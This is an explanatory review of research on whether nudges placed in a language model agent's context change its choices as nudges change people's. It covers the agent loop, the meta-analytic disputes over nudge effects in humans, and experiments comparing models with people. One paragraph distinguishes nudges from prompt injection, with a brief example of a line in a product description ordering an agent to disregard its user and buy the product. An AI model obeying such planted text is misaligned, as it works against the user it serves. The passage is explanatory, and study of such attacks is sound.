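# Do nudges placed in a language model agent's context change its decisions as nudges change people's?

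## What is a nudge, and how can one be put in an agent's context?

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that shifts what people pick while leaving every option available at about the same cost. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the term in their 2008 book *Nudge*, and governments, employers and shops have since tried nudges on savers, taxpayers and customers. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied them to language model agents. An agent of this kind is a model trained on large amounts of text that carries out a task for someone by operating a web page or running commands on a computer. Agents encounter nudges when they shop on pages designed to steer human customers, and the programmers who build agents also add their own steering messages while the agent works.

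### The definition and four everyday cases

Sunstein (2018), in *Misconceptions about nudges*, repeats the book's definition of a nudge as any feature of the choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Choice architecture is the arrangement in which someone decides, including the order of the options, their labels, which box is already ticked, and how many steps each option takes. Warnings and GPS routes are nudges under this definition, but taxes, subsidies and fines are not, because they change what the options cost. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, count placing healthy food at eye level as a nudge, but not banning or taxing unhealthy food.

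Sunstein (2014), in *Nudging*, gives everyday examples of the kinds of nudge that recur in the agent experiments. A default is the option that takes effect unless the chooser picks another, as when an employer enrols new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. A salience cue is a label, highlight or message that draws attention to one option or fact, such as large bold type on a health warning. Friction is the effort or the small steps needed to take an option, such as filling in a complicated application form for student aid. Sunstein writes that simplifying the form can raise college attendance as much as thousands of dollars of extra aid per student would. A reminder is a short message that brings back something the person already knew, such as a text about tomorrow's doctor's appointment.

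Some researchers distinguish interventions that reduce friction from those that add it. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which pools experiments on people, calls the first kind "nudges" and the second "sludge". Under Thaler and Sunstein's definition, either kind can be a nudge if the change in friction is small. Adding one click qualifies because it leaves the incentives unchanged, but adding a form that takes a day to fill in does not.

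The definition also doesn't require anyone to have planned the nudge. Every page has some order and some starting state, which is why Sunstein says that a new nudge typically replaces an old one. Researchers disagree about how much nudges affect people's behavior on average. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) found no evidence of an effect after correcting for the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones.

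### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a function that the model can request, such as opening a page, clicking a button or reading a file. Bolin (2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

The harness, which is the software around the model, first assembles a text. In Codex this text contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The model processes the text and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A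 single user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

A model's context is all the text it can read at a given step, though a browser agent may get a screenshot as well. The context includes the goal, the rules, the pages the agent has opened and its earlier actions. Apart from what it learned in training, the model has no other information to use. Codex resends the full history each time and relies on no memory elsewhere. The context has a maximum length, so when the history grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit details from early in the task. Anthropic reports that models recall information less accurately as the context fills up, even before it reaches that limit.

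A nudge can therefore reach a working agent only as a change in its context, which comes from either the environment or the harness.

### Through the environment

Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, built a small online grocery with six categories and two products in each, modelled on a shop that other researchers had used with people. Every agent got the same instructions from its user, to buy a few missing things for a meal with friends. It picked one product per category, reviewed the six on a summary page and confirmed the purchase. Some agents saw a neutral shop with no nudge, which was the control condition against which the researchers measured the nudges' effect. For other agents, one product in each pair was already selected when the page opened, so keeping it took no action. A third group saw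 a label about customer satisfaction on one product in each pair. The nudges were part of the page, which entered the agent's context because the agent opened it.

In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted version with decision models, a newer type of model that picks from a list of options and generates no text. At each step, the browser software gives the model the visible text of the page, the history of past actions, and the clickable elements as options. The agent then carries out the option the model rates most probable. A preselected product can affect the model only through this input.

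In both experiments, the nudge pointed to one product of each pair in half of the runs and to the other product in the other half, so that a product's popularity could not be mistaken for an effect of the nudge. This design also puts the target's share in the control condition near 50% whatever the model prefers, even if it buys the same bread every time. Kaltenpoth and colleagues' control shares of 47% to 49% are therefore not enough to support their interpretation that the models chose almost at chance.

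Web pages can change in ways that influence agents without an experimenter's involvement. Frey and Ethayarajh use the word "mecha-nudge" for a change in presentation that influences AI agents without materially worsening the choice for humans, whether or not anyone intended it. They examined over six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, and found that the wording of listings better predicted whether a model would select the product after the release of ChatGPT. This is evidence that the text has more bearing on the model's choice than it used to, but it doesn't show that models select the sellers' products more often.

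### Through the harness

The harness assembles the context before every step, so it can add a sentence that neither the user nor any web page wrote. Programmers call this reminder injection. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes its use in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. If the agent declares the job finished while an item on its to-do list is still open, the harness appends a short message listing that item and calls the model again. The message is then the last thing in the context before the agent's next action.

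In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model, the "memory agent", writes reminders for the main model. It keeps its own record of the task and runs at the first step and then at fixed intervals. Each time, it either adds nothing or adds a reminder to the main model's next call, as extra context for that call only.

### Orders, facts and attacks

A harness can add orders, facts and reminders to the context in the same way, so you can't tell which kind a message is from how it arrived. If the permissions in Codex change in the middle of a task, the harness appends a message with the new rules, which are an order. If the working folder changes, it appends a message with the new folder, which is a fact.

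An order states the action its author wants, such as "Buy the cheaper milk", and an agent that complies is doing its job. By that standard, many injected reminders are nudges only in a loose sense. Bui writes that OpenDev's reminders "reinforce existing instructions; they do not introduce new ones". Such a reminder makes an instruction more prominent, as a salience cue would, but it is still an instruction. OpenDev also sends it in the user role, which normally marks the words of the person who set the task. Bolin lists the roles in descending priority as system, developer, user and assistant. So when a reminder changes what an agent does, obedience may explain a good part of the change. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the agent is sensitive to presentation than a shift toward a preselected carton of milk would be.

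Nudges are harder to separate from information, since Sunstein himself allows that some nudges work by informing people. Kaltenpoth and colleagues used the label "This product has the highest customer satisfaction in the 'X' category", which an agent choosing for someone else arguably should give some weight. The experimenters attached the label to each product in a pair in half of the runs, so it cannot always have been true, but each agent saw only one version and had no way to find this out. Preselecting a product states no fact about it, although people sometimes take a default as a hint that the option is good, and a model might too. If a satisfaction label changes more choices than a default does, part of the difference may be a reasonable response to apparent evidence.

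Whether a reminder adds emphasis or information depends on what else is in the context, which an experimenter can inspect. A reminder adds only emphasis if the model can still read the fact it repeats, but it adds information if the harness has cut that fact to save space. The reminders in *Remember When It Matters* can do either, since they may restate requirements, facts about the environment, earlier attempts and diagnoses of failures, in systems that may have shortened the history.

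Nudges also need to be distinguished from attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that the agent will process. For example, a line in a product description might order the agent to disregard its user and buy the product. Halimeh and colleagues set nudges apart as routine features of web pages that an agent encounters during ordinary tasks. Frey and Ethayarajh argue that injection acts directly on the model and often removes options, while a nudge acts on the environment and leaves the options in place. Their point about options is the more useful one, because a command hidden in a web page is also part of the environment and ends up in the same context as the honest labels. The better test is whether the text is presented as an order from someone entitled to give one. A false satisfaction label fits neither category well, because it is deceptive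 but removes no option and gives no order.

### Three measures of an effect

Researchers measure a nudge's effect in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which of two effects looks larger. The simplest measure is the percentage-point effect, which is the share of choosers who pick the target option with the nudge minus the share who pick it without the nudge. For example, if a nudge raises the share from 50% to 60%, the effect is 10 percentage points.

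The odds ratio compares odds instead of shares. Odds are the share that chose the target divided by the share that did not, so 50% gives odds of 1 and 60% gives 60/40, or 1.5. Dividing 1.5 by 1 gives an odds ratio of 1.5.

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and a common rule of thumb calls 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2023), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical trials, list standardized differences of this kind under continuous outcomes and odds ratios under yes-or-no ones. Buying the target is a yes-or-no outcome. Reviews of nudges in people often report d, however, so anyone who wants to set agents beside people has to convert:

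d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

The formula assumes that each choice reflects a continuous leaning toward the target, and that these leanings follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. The nudge shifts the whole curve by the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. Dividing that shift by the curve's standard deviation, π/√3 or about 1.81, gives d. For an odds ratio of 1.5, the logarithm is 0.405 and d is about 0.22.

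Two more invented nudges start from higher shares:

| Share without nudge | Share with nudge | Percentage points | Odds ratio | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 2.67 | 0.54 |
| 98% | 99.5% | 1.5 | 4.06 | 0.77 |

The effects get smaller down the table when measured in percentage points, but larger by the other two measures, because the share that refuses the target falls by a larger proportion. The nudge in the top row cuts that share from 50% to 40%, a fall of a fifth, while the one below it cuts it from 10% to 4%, a fall of more than half. Both rankings are correct. Percentage points measure how many choices changed, which is what a shopkeeper would want to know, but when 90% already choose the target, a nudge can add at most 10 points. Odds ratios account for that ceiling, but they become very large and unstable near it.

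This happens with real agents. Kaltenpoth and colleagues found that one decision model, Decision-1, took the preselected product in 97.5% of choices and another, Jev, in 99.9%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. The models' fitted log odds ratios are 3.71 and 9.41, which convert to d values of about 2.0 and 5.2. Each model made 1,200 choices in that condition, so Jev chose a different product about once. One more such choice would have halved Jev's odds of taking the preselected product and lowered its d by nearly 0.4, but it would have changed the share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

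At exactly 100%, calculating the odds means dividing by zero, so the odds ratio has no finite value. Halimeh and colleagues had this problem, mostly with two Claude models, and kept their estimates finite by using a statistical method that starts from a mild assumption about plausible effects. They caution that at the 100% ceiling the estimate depends partly on that assumption. A claim that agents respond more strongly than people is easier to trust when it gives the effects in percentage points alongside both control shares.

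## How large are nudge effects in people?

Published estimates of the average nudge's effect range from just below zero to a d of 0.45, and most are based on the same few hundred studies. Researchers disagree about how many failed experiments went unpublished, and some doubt that an average over such different interventions is meaningful. A complete record of trials by two US government teams is easier to interpret, and it shows that the average nudge moved behavior by 1.4 percentage points. Experiments on defaults are also easier to interpret, and they often find much larger effects.

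### A pool of more than 440 effects

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled over 450 effects from more than 200 studies, with about 2.1 million participants, and reported an average d of 0.45. Within months they lowered this to 0.43. According to the blog post *How effective is nudging? #3*, they had updated 50 effect sizes and dropped a few that came from a retracted study, leaving 447 effects. The revision was unrelated to publication bias.

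They sorted the nudges into three families. "Decision information" covers what people are told, as when an energy company sends households a letter comparing their consumption with their neighbors'. "Decision structure" covers how options are arranged, including which one is the default. "Decision assistance" helps people act on their intentions, mainly through reminders and advance commitments. In the first version of the paper, the family averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.55. Decision structure had the highest average, and defaults alone averaged 0.62. The effects varied enormously, and the team estimated that about 15% of interventions would backfire.

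Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in their data. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as you'd expect if small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. When they corrected for this bias, the average fell to 0.31 if they assumed it was moderate, and to 0.03 (0.08 in the revised data) if they assumed it was severe. They thought the data only partly supported the severe case, and they kept the uncorrected average as their main result.

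### How a correction for missing studies works

Selective publication can inflate the average effect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 teams test the same nudge, whose true effect is a d of 0.1, with about 50 people in each group. In groups that small, estimates vary widely by chance, and a result is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 0.39. About 72 teams will exceed that by chance, and their estimates will average 0.48. If journals publish all 72 but only a tenth of the other 928, a reviewer will find 165 studies with an average of 0.25, two and a half times the true effect.

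A selection model uses the published studies to estimate both the true effects and how many results went unpublished. The statistician assumes that the true effects follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, with an unknown average and spread, that each study has the random error expected for its size, and that non-significant results have an unknown probability of being published. A computer then searches for the values that make the published results most likely. If many results fall just above the significance threshold and few just below it, the estimated probability will be low, suggesting that journals or researchers held back null results. In the invented example, the model would estimate that one in ten null results was published, give each of those ten times the weight, and arrive back at 0.1.

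A different method uses only the relation between a study's effect and its precision. It fits a line to the effects plotted against their standard errors and extends the line to a standard error of zero. The line's value there estimates the effect an infinitely large study would find.

Robust Bayesian meta-analysis combines both methods. It fits many models to the same data, with and without a true average effect of zero and with and without publication bias, then averages their estimates. Models that predicted the data better get more weight. It also gives a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if the average effect is zero with how probable they are if it isn't. By the usual rule of thumb, a factor between 3 and 10 is moderate evidence for zero, and a factor above 10 is strong evidence.

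Maier and colleagues applied this method to the revised pool in 2022, with these results:

| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Bayes factor for a zero average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 33.8 |
| Structure | 0.58 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 9.1 |

The evidence against an average effect is strong for information nudges and moderate for assistance nudges, which include reminders. The data are inconclusive for structure nudges, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. They are also inconclusive for all nudges combined, where a Bayes factor of 0.95 means the data are about equally probable with or without an effect. When the team kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the overall average rose to 0.11 and the data were about three times as probable with a real effect as without one. The "No evidence" in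 the letter's title is therefore a stronger claim than some of its results support.

Two other letters appeared with it. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three corrections on the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They still thought that some nudges work very well under conditions that nobody has properly identified, and they named defaults as an exception to their pessimism. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, plotted the individual effects and found that in most areas they stop abruptly at or just below zero, as if unfavorable results had been removed. A few very large effects also pull the average up, so 63% of the effects lie below it.

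### What the average is an average of

Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) objected later that year, in *Meaningless Means #1*, to both the corrected and uncorrected averages. (Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn sign their blog, Data Colada, with their first names.) They looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two categories. Among reminders, the smallest effect came from a study of Danish students offered a vegetarian meal. With the label "dish of the day", 4 of 37 chose it, and without the label 7 of 47 did. The largest came from a study of text messages telling teenagers to go to bed. The messages had no significant effect across all 46 teenagers, but the averages included only the result for the 20 who were non-Hispanic White, a d of 1.18. Among food nudges, the largest effect was a d of 3.08, from a cafeteria whose customers ate more pasta on days when it served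 bigger portions. Barbara Rolls, whose lab ran the cafeteria study, told them that it had involved no nudging.

They also object that an average can be meaningless even when the numbers don't vary. If three structures are two stories, two meters and two people high, the average is 2 and the spread is zero, but the 2 is meaningless because the units differ. They also found a true average of zero hard to believe, because some nudges plainly have large effects and others would have to backfire badly enough to cancel them out. They thought it more likely that the corrections don't work.

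Maier's team replied in *Rejoinder*, on Bayesian Spectacles. They agreed that good practice would not pool such different nudges, but said they had used the existing pool to check its headline result. With hindsight, they would have put "No overall evidence" in their title. They still defended the average as practically useful, because an agency deciding whether to use more nudges in health care, for example, wants to know the likely effect of a randomly chosen nudge. An average also helps to discount lucky results. For example, the teenagers' estimate falls from 1.18 to 0.07 when it is combined with the results of the other assistance studies.

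A d of 1.18 from twenty people should be heavily discounted. But the 0.07 estimate depends on the assumption that bedtime messages belong in the same category as commitment schemes and menu labels, which the bloggers dispute.

The rejoinder also gives a standard deviation of 0.32 for the true effects after correction. The team calculates that 21.5% of nudges in the academic literature have an effect above 0.3. A bell curve with that standard deviation and an average of 0.04 also puts about 45% of nudges below zero. Those nudges would push people at least slightly the wrong way, and most of those results would have gone unpublished.

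### The dispute in 2026

In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) applied the same correction to 144 estimates from 91 field studies of attempts to make people save energy, recycle, drive less and so on without paying them. The average effect was already small before the correction, with a d of about 0.09 in the desired direction, and fell to zero after it, with a Bayes factor of 63.5.

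This result depends heavily on one kind of correction. Nearly all the weight in the combined analysis went to the method that extends a line to a standard error of zero. With selection models alone, the average was 0.06 and the evidence was inconclusive. The line method treats the larger effects in small trials as a distortion, but sometimes they are real. For example, small trials may recruit volunteers, and in this collection the uncorrected average was 0.28 for people who had chosen to join a study and 0.04 for people who had not.

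Most of the 144 estimates also concern information, appeals and similar efforts. Hardaker and colleagues list only 11 under "nudges", too few to settle how large the effect is. For those 11, the correction reduced the effect from 0.35 to 0.17, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.45.

In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* returned to the original pool and challenged the assumption that nudge effects follow a bell curve. Of the observed effects, 91% are positive, and most sit just above zero, with a long tail of large ones. A model that assumes a bell curve will fit these as the upper half of a curve centered near zero, which implies that the lower half went unpublished. But the published effects would look the same if most nudges do a little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. Because the data fit both explanations, the near-zero average comes partly from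 assuming a bell curve. The cliff that Bakdash and Marusich found might also be the natural edge of the distribution.

The alternative numbers in the post are less persuasive because they exclude negative effects or results. Replication Index calculates that the positive true effects average 0.26 under Maier's model and 0.44 under one of Szaszi's. A method that fits only the positive results, without assuming a bell curve, gives 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. Even if the true average of all effects were zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive ones would average 0.24. An official choosing a nudge doesn't know beforehand whether its effect will be positive, so they can't expect the average of the positive effects alone.

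### Trials with no missing results

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) uses trials from two "nudge units", teams that test behavioral ideas for governments. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with US federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mainly with cities. Both had recorded every trial since 2015, whatever the result, so the set includes the failures. A typical trial compared a standard email about a military savings plan with a shorter, personalized one that set out clear steps for re-enrolling.

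The two economists kept the randomized trials that had a control group and a yes-or-no outcome, and excluded those that used cash incentives or changed a default. They applied the same rules to trials published in academic journals, and also excluded laboratory experiments and studies of hypothetical choices from that group.

| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
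| Nudges | 74 | 241 |
| People | 505,337 | 23.5 million |
| Average share without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average effect, percentage points | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Median effect, percentage points | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |

In percentage points, the average effect in the journals is six times as large as in the government trials, but the gap is narrower in odds. The average log odds ratios are 0.50 for the journals and 0.27 for the government trials, which convert to d values of about 0.28 and 0.15. Some of the government trials started from very low shares, and a small gain changes the odds more when the share is near 0% or 100%. Converting the government trials' average shares directly, from 17.3% to 18.7%, gives a d of only about 0.05. The effect size therefore depends on whether the trials are averaged before or after converting to odds.

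Publication bias explains most of the gap. DellaVigna and Linos fitted a selection model to the journal trials and estimated that researchers were ten times less likely to write up and publish a trial without a significant result. Without this bias, the journal average would have been 3.9 points. Small samples made the bias worse, because the typical journal trial could reliably detect only effects of about 6 points or more. Trials with significant results therefore tended to show large effects, either because the nudge was strong or by luck.

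Most of the remaining gap between the journal and government trials comes from the kinds of nudge tested. Over a quarter of the journal nudges reached people in person, compared with fewer than 1% of the government ones, which mostly came by email, letter or postcard. Whether academics took part made little difference. Reminders and planning prompts averaged 2.5 points in the government trials and 5.0 in the journals. Social cues, such as telling people what their neighbors do, averaged 0.9 points in the government trials and 13.8 in the journals. The gap nearly closes for choice design, which means asking people to make an active choice or making some options more prominent. These nudges averaged 7.0 points in the government trials and 8.9 in the journals. The government figure is rough because it comes from only 15 nudges, but it fits the earlier finding that nudges that change the structure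 of a choice hold up better than those that provide information.

*Scaling Nudges* (2025) uses the economist John List's term "voltage drop" for the weakening of successful interventions in wider use. Judging by the nudge-unit evidence, a good part of this drop is only apparent, because *Scaling Nudges* and similar work start from published effects that selection may already have inflated.

*Meaningless Means #2* (Data Colada, 2022) also criticized the journal average of 8.7 points. It showed that the three largest effects all came from one paper, set in a Swedish supermarket, where someone dressed as an employee spoke to shoppers about organic bananas. Telling shoppers that the organic bananas cost no more than other brands seemingly raised the organic share from 25% to 76%, but the 25% came from the previous week's sales, with no random assignment. Removing that paper lowers the journal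 average to 6.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos rechecked half of the journal effects, accepted the new figure and noted that it is still far above 1.4 points.

The government trials also bear on the argument about bell curves, because at least three quarters of their nudges had estimates above zero. The median was 0.5 points, and a few large effects pulled the average up to about the 75th percentile. This is the lopsided shape that Replication Index proposed, with few nudges backfiring, though most of the effects are tiny. The trials tested a different mix of nudges from the disputed pool, so they don't prove what that pool would look like with its missing studies restored. But they make it hard to believe that nearly half of ordinary nudges do harm.

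### Defaults

The economists left defaults out of the 1.4-point figure. The nudge units had changed a default in only one trial, because governments can rarely do so as part of sending a letter.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 people and found that defaults had an average effect of d = 0.68. In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the average difference was 27 percentage points. Of the 58 results, 46 were significantly positive, 10 were not significant and 2 were significantly negative.

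Publication bias seems to be less of a problem for defaults, though the tests are weak. Trim and fill, a common method, looks for gaps in the pattern of results and adds imaginary studies to fill them. Szaszi and colleagues used it as one of their three corrections, and it cut the average for nudges in general to 0.08. For defaults, it raised the average from 0.68 to 0.80, because the studies that seemed to be missing had larger effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that such tests are unreliable when effects vary as much as these do. Nobody in this dispute has published a robust Bayesian analysis of defaults alone, and the corrected figure for structure, 0.12, combines defaults with other changes to the options.

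We would expect defaults to have large effects because they also decide for everyone who does nothing, whereas a reminder has to get somebody to act. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices than on environmental ones, and larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. In one environmental case from the Data Colada posts, economists registering for a conference could pay a fee to offset the carbon from their flights. When they had to opt in, 39% paid, and when they had to opt out, 44% did.

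The 27 points are the difference between a default for the option and a default against it. They are not directly comparable with the results from the agent experiments described earlier, where the control was a page with nothing selected. If a default affects people equally in both directions, its effect against a neutral page would be about half as large, or 14 points.

### What to compare agents with

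We can reasonably expect a default to shift people's choices by 10 to 30 percentage points, depending on the comparison, with some cases near zero. For a typical message sent to a large population, we can expect a shift of one or two points, and often less. Some individual nudges fall well outside both ranges. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) stress in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that the same nudge can be highly effective in some conditions and ineffective in others.

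A label that moved an agent's choices by 10 percentage points would therefore be a very strong nudge compared with government letters, but an ordinary one compared with the nudges reported in academic journals. Most agent experiments so far are more like the journal trials, because they are also small studies by researchers who decide what to publish.

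## Do agents follow nudges more than people in the same game?

Many language models follow nudges more readily than people playing the same game, but the strongest models come close to people. A model that follows a nudge often loses nothing by doing so. The evidence comes mainly from one research group. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compares the choices of fourteen models in a game about baskets of prizes with records of people playing it. The agents and people played matching rounds under the same rules, whereas published averages for people combine results from letters, menus and pension forms.

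The paper appeared in PNAS in June 2026. The group had posted a preprint a year earlier, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), which covered eight older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A still earlier workshop paper, *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making*, tested only the default nudge. The PNAS paper added six newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The preprint and the PNAS paper used different statistical models on the same human data, so some of their figures for people differ.

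### The rules

The human data come from *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2023), which used the game to test predictions about how people weigh information against what they give up to get it. Each round shows a table with a column for every basket and a row for every type of prize. The player can see what each type is worth, and these values always add up to 30 points. Each cell hides how many prizes of that type the basket holds, from 0 to 10 and 5 on average. In most versions, the player loses 2 points for each cell they open. They open as many cells as they like and then pick a basket. Their score is the total value of the prizes in that basket, minus the points lost by opening cells.

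In the example from the instructions, A prizes are worth 23 points and B prizes 7. The player opens three cells and learns that Basket 2 has four A prizes, Basket 4 has five A prizes and Basket 3 has three B prizes. They pick Basket 4, which turns out to have four B prizes as well:

(5 × 23) + (4 × 7) − (3 × 2) = 143 − 6 = 137 points

This is a poor round. A basket with five prizes of each type is worth 5 × 30 = 150 points, so a player who picks a basket without opening any cells earns 150 on average. Opening cells helps only if it reveals a basket with many valuable prizes. Each additional A prize is worth 23 points, so a good player would open cells in the A row and ignore the B row. A player using the best possible strategy earns about 184 points a round.

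People clicked on a graphical table and earned one cent for every 30 points, so a typical round was worth five or six cents. Models received the table as text, with question marks for the hidden cells, and called functions to open a cell or pick a basket. The models went through nearly the same instructions, quiz and practice rounds as people, and were also promised real money. For each nudge, every model played 300 to 340 rounds with each of three prompt styles, and about half or more of those rounds included the nudge.

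### Accepting a recommended basket

In the default experiment, half of the rounds opened with a message offering the player the basket with the most prizes, whatever those prizes were worth. The player was told that this basket paid the most when all prizes were equally valuable. If the player accepted, the round ended at no cost, and if they declined, they searched as usual.

This isn't a pure default, because the player had to accept or decline. The instructions also called the basket "recommended", and the message included a true and useful fact about it. The wording may matter a lot, because in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), a trivial rewording made a model follow a default it had resisted.

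Without the offer, people ended up with the same basket in 51% of rounds, since a basket with many prizes is often a good one. With the offer, the share rose by 37 percentage points to 88%. The odds ratio is about 7, well above the average for defaults in the human research. A large effect is unsurprising because the offer saved people the trouble and expense of searching.

Without an offer, most models chose the basket about as often as people did. With the offer, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini took the basket in 100% of rounds, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini in 99%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 94%. A model that goes from 51% to 99% has moved 48 points, not dramatically more than people's 37, but its odds ratio is about 95. People still passed over the basket in about one in eight rounds, while these models almost never did.

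GPT-3.5 Turbo had the largest shift in percentage points, choosing the proposed basket in 34% of rounds without the nudge and 99% with it. It usually picked a basket without opening any cells. Some rounds had two baskets and others had five, so if these were equally common, random picks would match the proposed basket in about 35% of rounds. The model was apparently guessing when no message named a basket.

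These seven are half of the fourteen models. Five others (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the two Gemini 2.5 models) did not differ significantly from people. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were also close to people in the preprint, at about 90%. So the finding that "most" agents are more sensitive than people is a little too strong for defaults.

### Taking a random suggestion

Another version of the game had six baskets and began with a message highlighting one, such as "Consider basket 6 - it has 8 A prizes!" The experimenters chose the basket at random, but the message always revealed that basket's highest prize count for free.

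Some of these suggestions are worth taking. In that example, A prizes are worth 19 points each, so eight of them alone are worth 152. A high count of a one-point prize adds little to a basket's total. Someone who took every suggestion would average 150 points, the same as someone who picked blindly.

People chose the suggested basket in 35% of rounds in the PNAS paper and 37% in the preprint. This is about twice the one in six expected by chance, and some of the excess is reasonable, because the player has learned something good about that basket for free. All eight models in the preprint took the suggestion far more often, from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 64% for GPT-4o to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. In the PNAS paper, eight of the fourteen models took it significantly more often than people did, but the gap was not significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 or o3.

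In some rounds, the suggestion came after the player had picked one of five baskets. A sixth basket then appeared with its best cell open. People switched to it in 25% of these rounds according to the PNAS figures, or 34% according to the preprint. Many models switched in 42% to 77% of them, but o3-Mini, which took most early suggestions, switched in only 7% (15% in the preprint).

Cherep and colleagues count this drop as another kind of oversensitivity, arguing that a suggestion is worth the same whenever it arrives. However, its timing affects what the player can compare it with.

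At the start, every basket looks equally good. By the end, the player has usually found a decent one, and a random new basket has only a one-in-six chance of being the best of the six. A low switching rate is therefore not a mistake in itself. The high rates are harder to defend because, according to the preprint, the three GPT models often switched even when the new basket was worse than the one they had.

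### Opening the cheap cells first

The third experiment changed the price of information. There were five baskets and three types of prize, and opening a cell normally cost 3 points. In half of the rounds, the cells in one row cost 1 point each. This discount reduces friction, but it is a borderline nudge because it works through a price. A player could save at most 10 points per round, and typically earned about 170.

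The researchers recorded which row the player opened first. The cheap row was a good guide if it belonged to the most valuable prize and a poor one otherwise. People opened it first in 94% of rounds when it was a good guide and in 57% when it was a poor one. When it was a poor guide, eight of the fourteen models opened it first much more often than people did, from 83% of rounds for GPT-4o to 100% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The eight included newer models, with GPT-5 Mini at 95% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 86%. Again, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people.

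A discounted row is sometimes a good place to start. Suppose the prizes are worth 1, 13 and 16 points, and the 13-point row is on sale. Each of its cells provides nearly as much information as one in the 16-point row, at a third of the price, so it makes sense to open it first. If the 1-point row were on sale instead, starting there would be a waste. The figures of 57% and 83% to 100% combine both situations, so they don't measure errors. They show that people paid attention to the prize values, whereas a model that opens the discounted row first 100% of the time can't be taking those values into account.

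Some models responded weakly to the discount. Even when the cheap row was the most valuable, GPT-3.5 Turbo opened it first in only 24% of rounds and Claude 3 Haiku in 1%. When the preprint pooled rounds where the discount was a good guide with rounds where it was a poor one, people opened the cheap row first in 81% of rounds, more often than most of the eight models. Several of the older models often picked a basket without opening anything, which may partly explain the models' lower rates.

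On the pooled measure, the discount shifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than it shifted people. The model went from 66% without the discount to 93% with it (an odds ratio of 6.8), and people went from 58% to 81% (an odds ratio of 3.1). Both shifts are rough estimates because the comparison row in the undiscounted rounds does not appear to have been drawn at random from the three. If it had been, players should have opened it first in a third of those rounds whatever their strategy, but people's figure was 58%.

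### Following a nudge and losing by it

Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reported the study for the news site PsyPost. The word "misleading" fits only some of these nudges. The recommended basket was usually good, the random suggestions were no better than average, and the discount saved points for anyone who used it. Average earnings per round in the preprint show how much this matters:

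| Nudge | People, without it | People, with it | GPT-4o, without it | GPT-4o, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended basket | 160.9 | 174.9 | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| Early random suggestion | 171.0 | 172.1 | 171.4 | 158.9 at most |
| Cheap row | 169.2 | 178.8 | 163.0 | 172.3 |

GPT-4o followed all three nudges more than people did. It gained slightly more than people from the recommendation and about the same from the discount. The random suggestions lowered its score by at least 12 points a round but did not lower people's scores.

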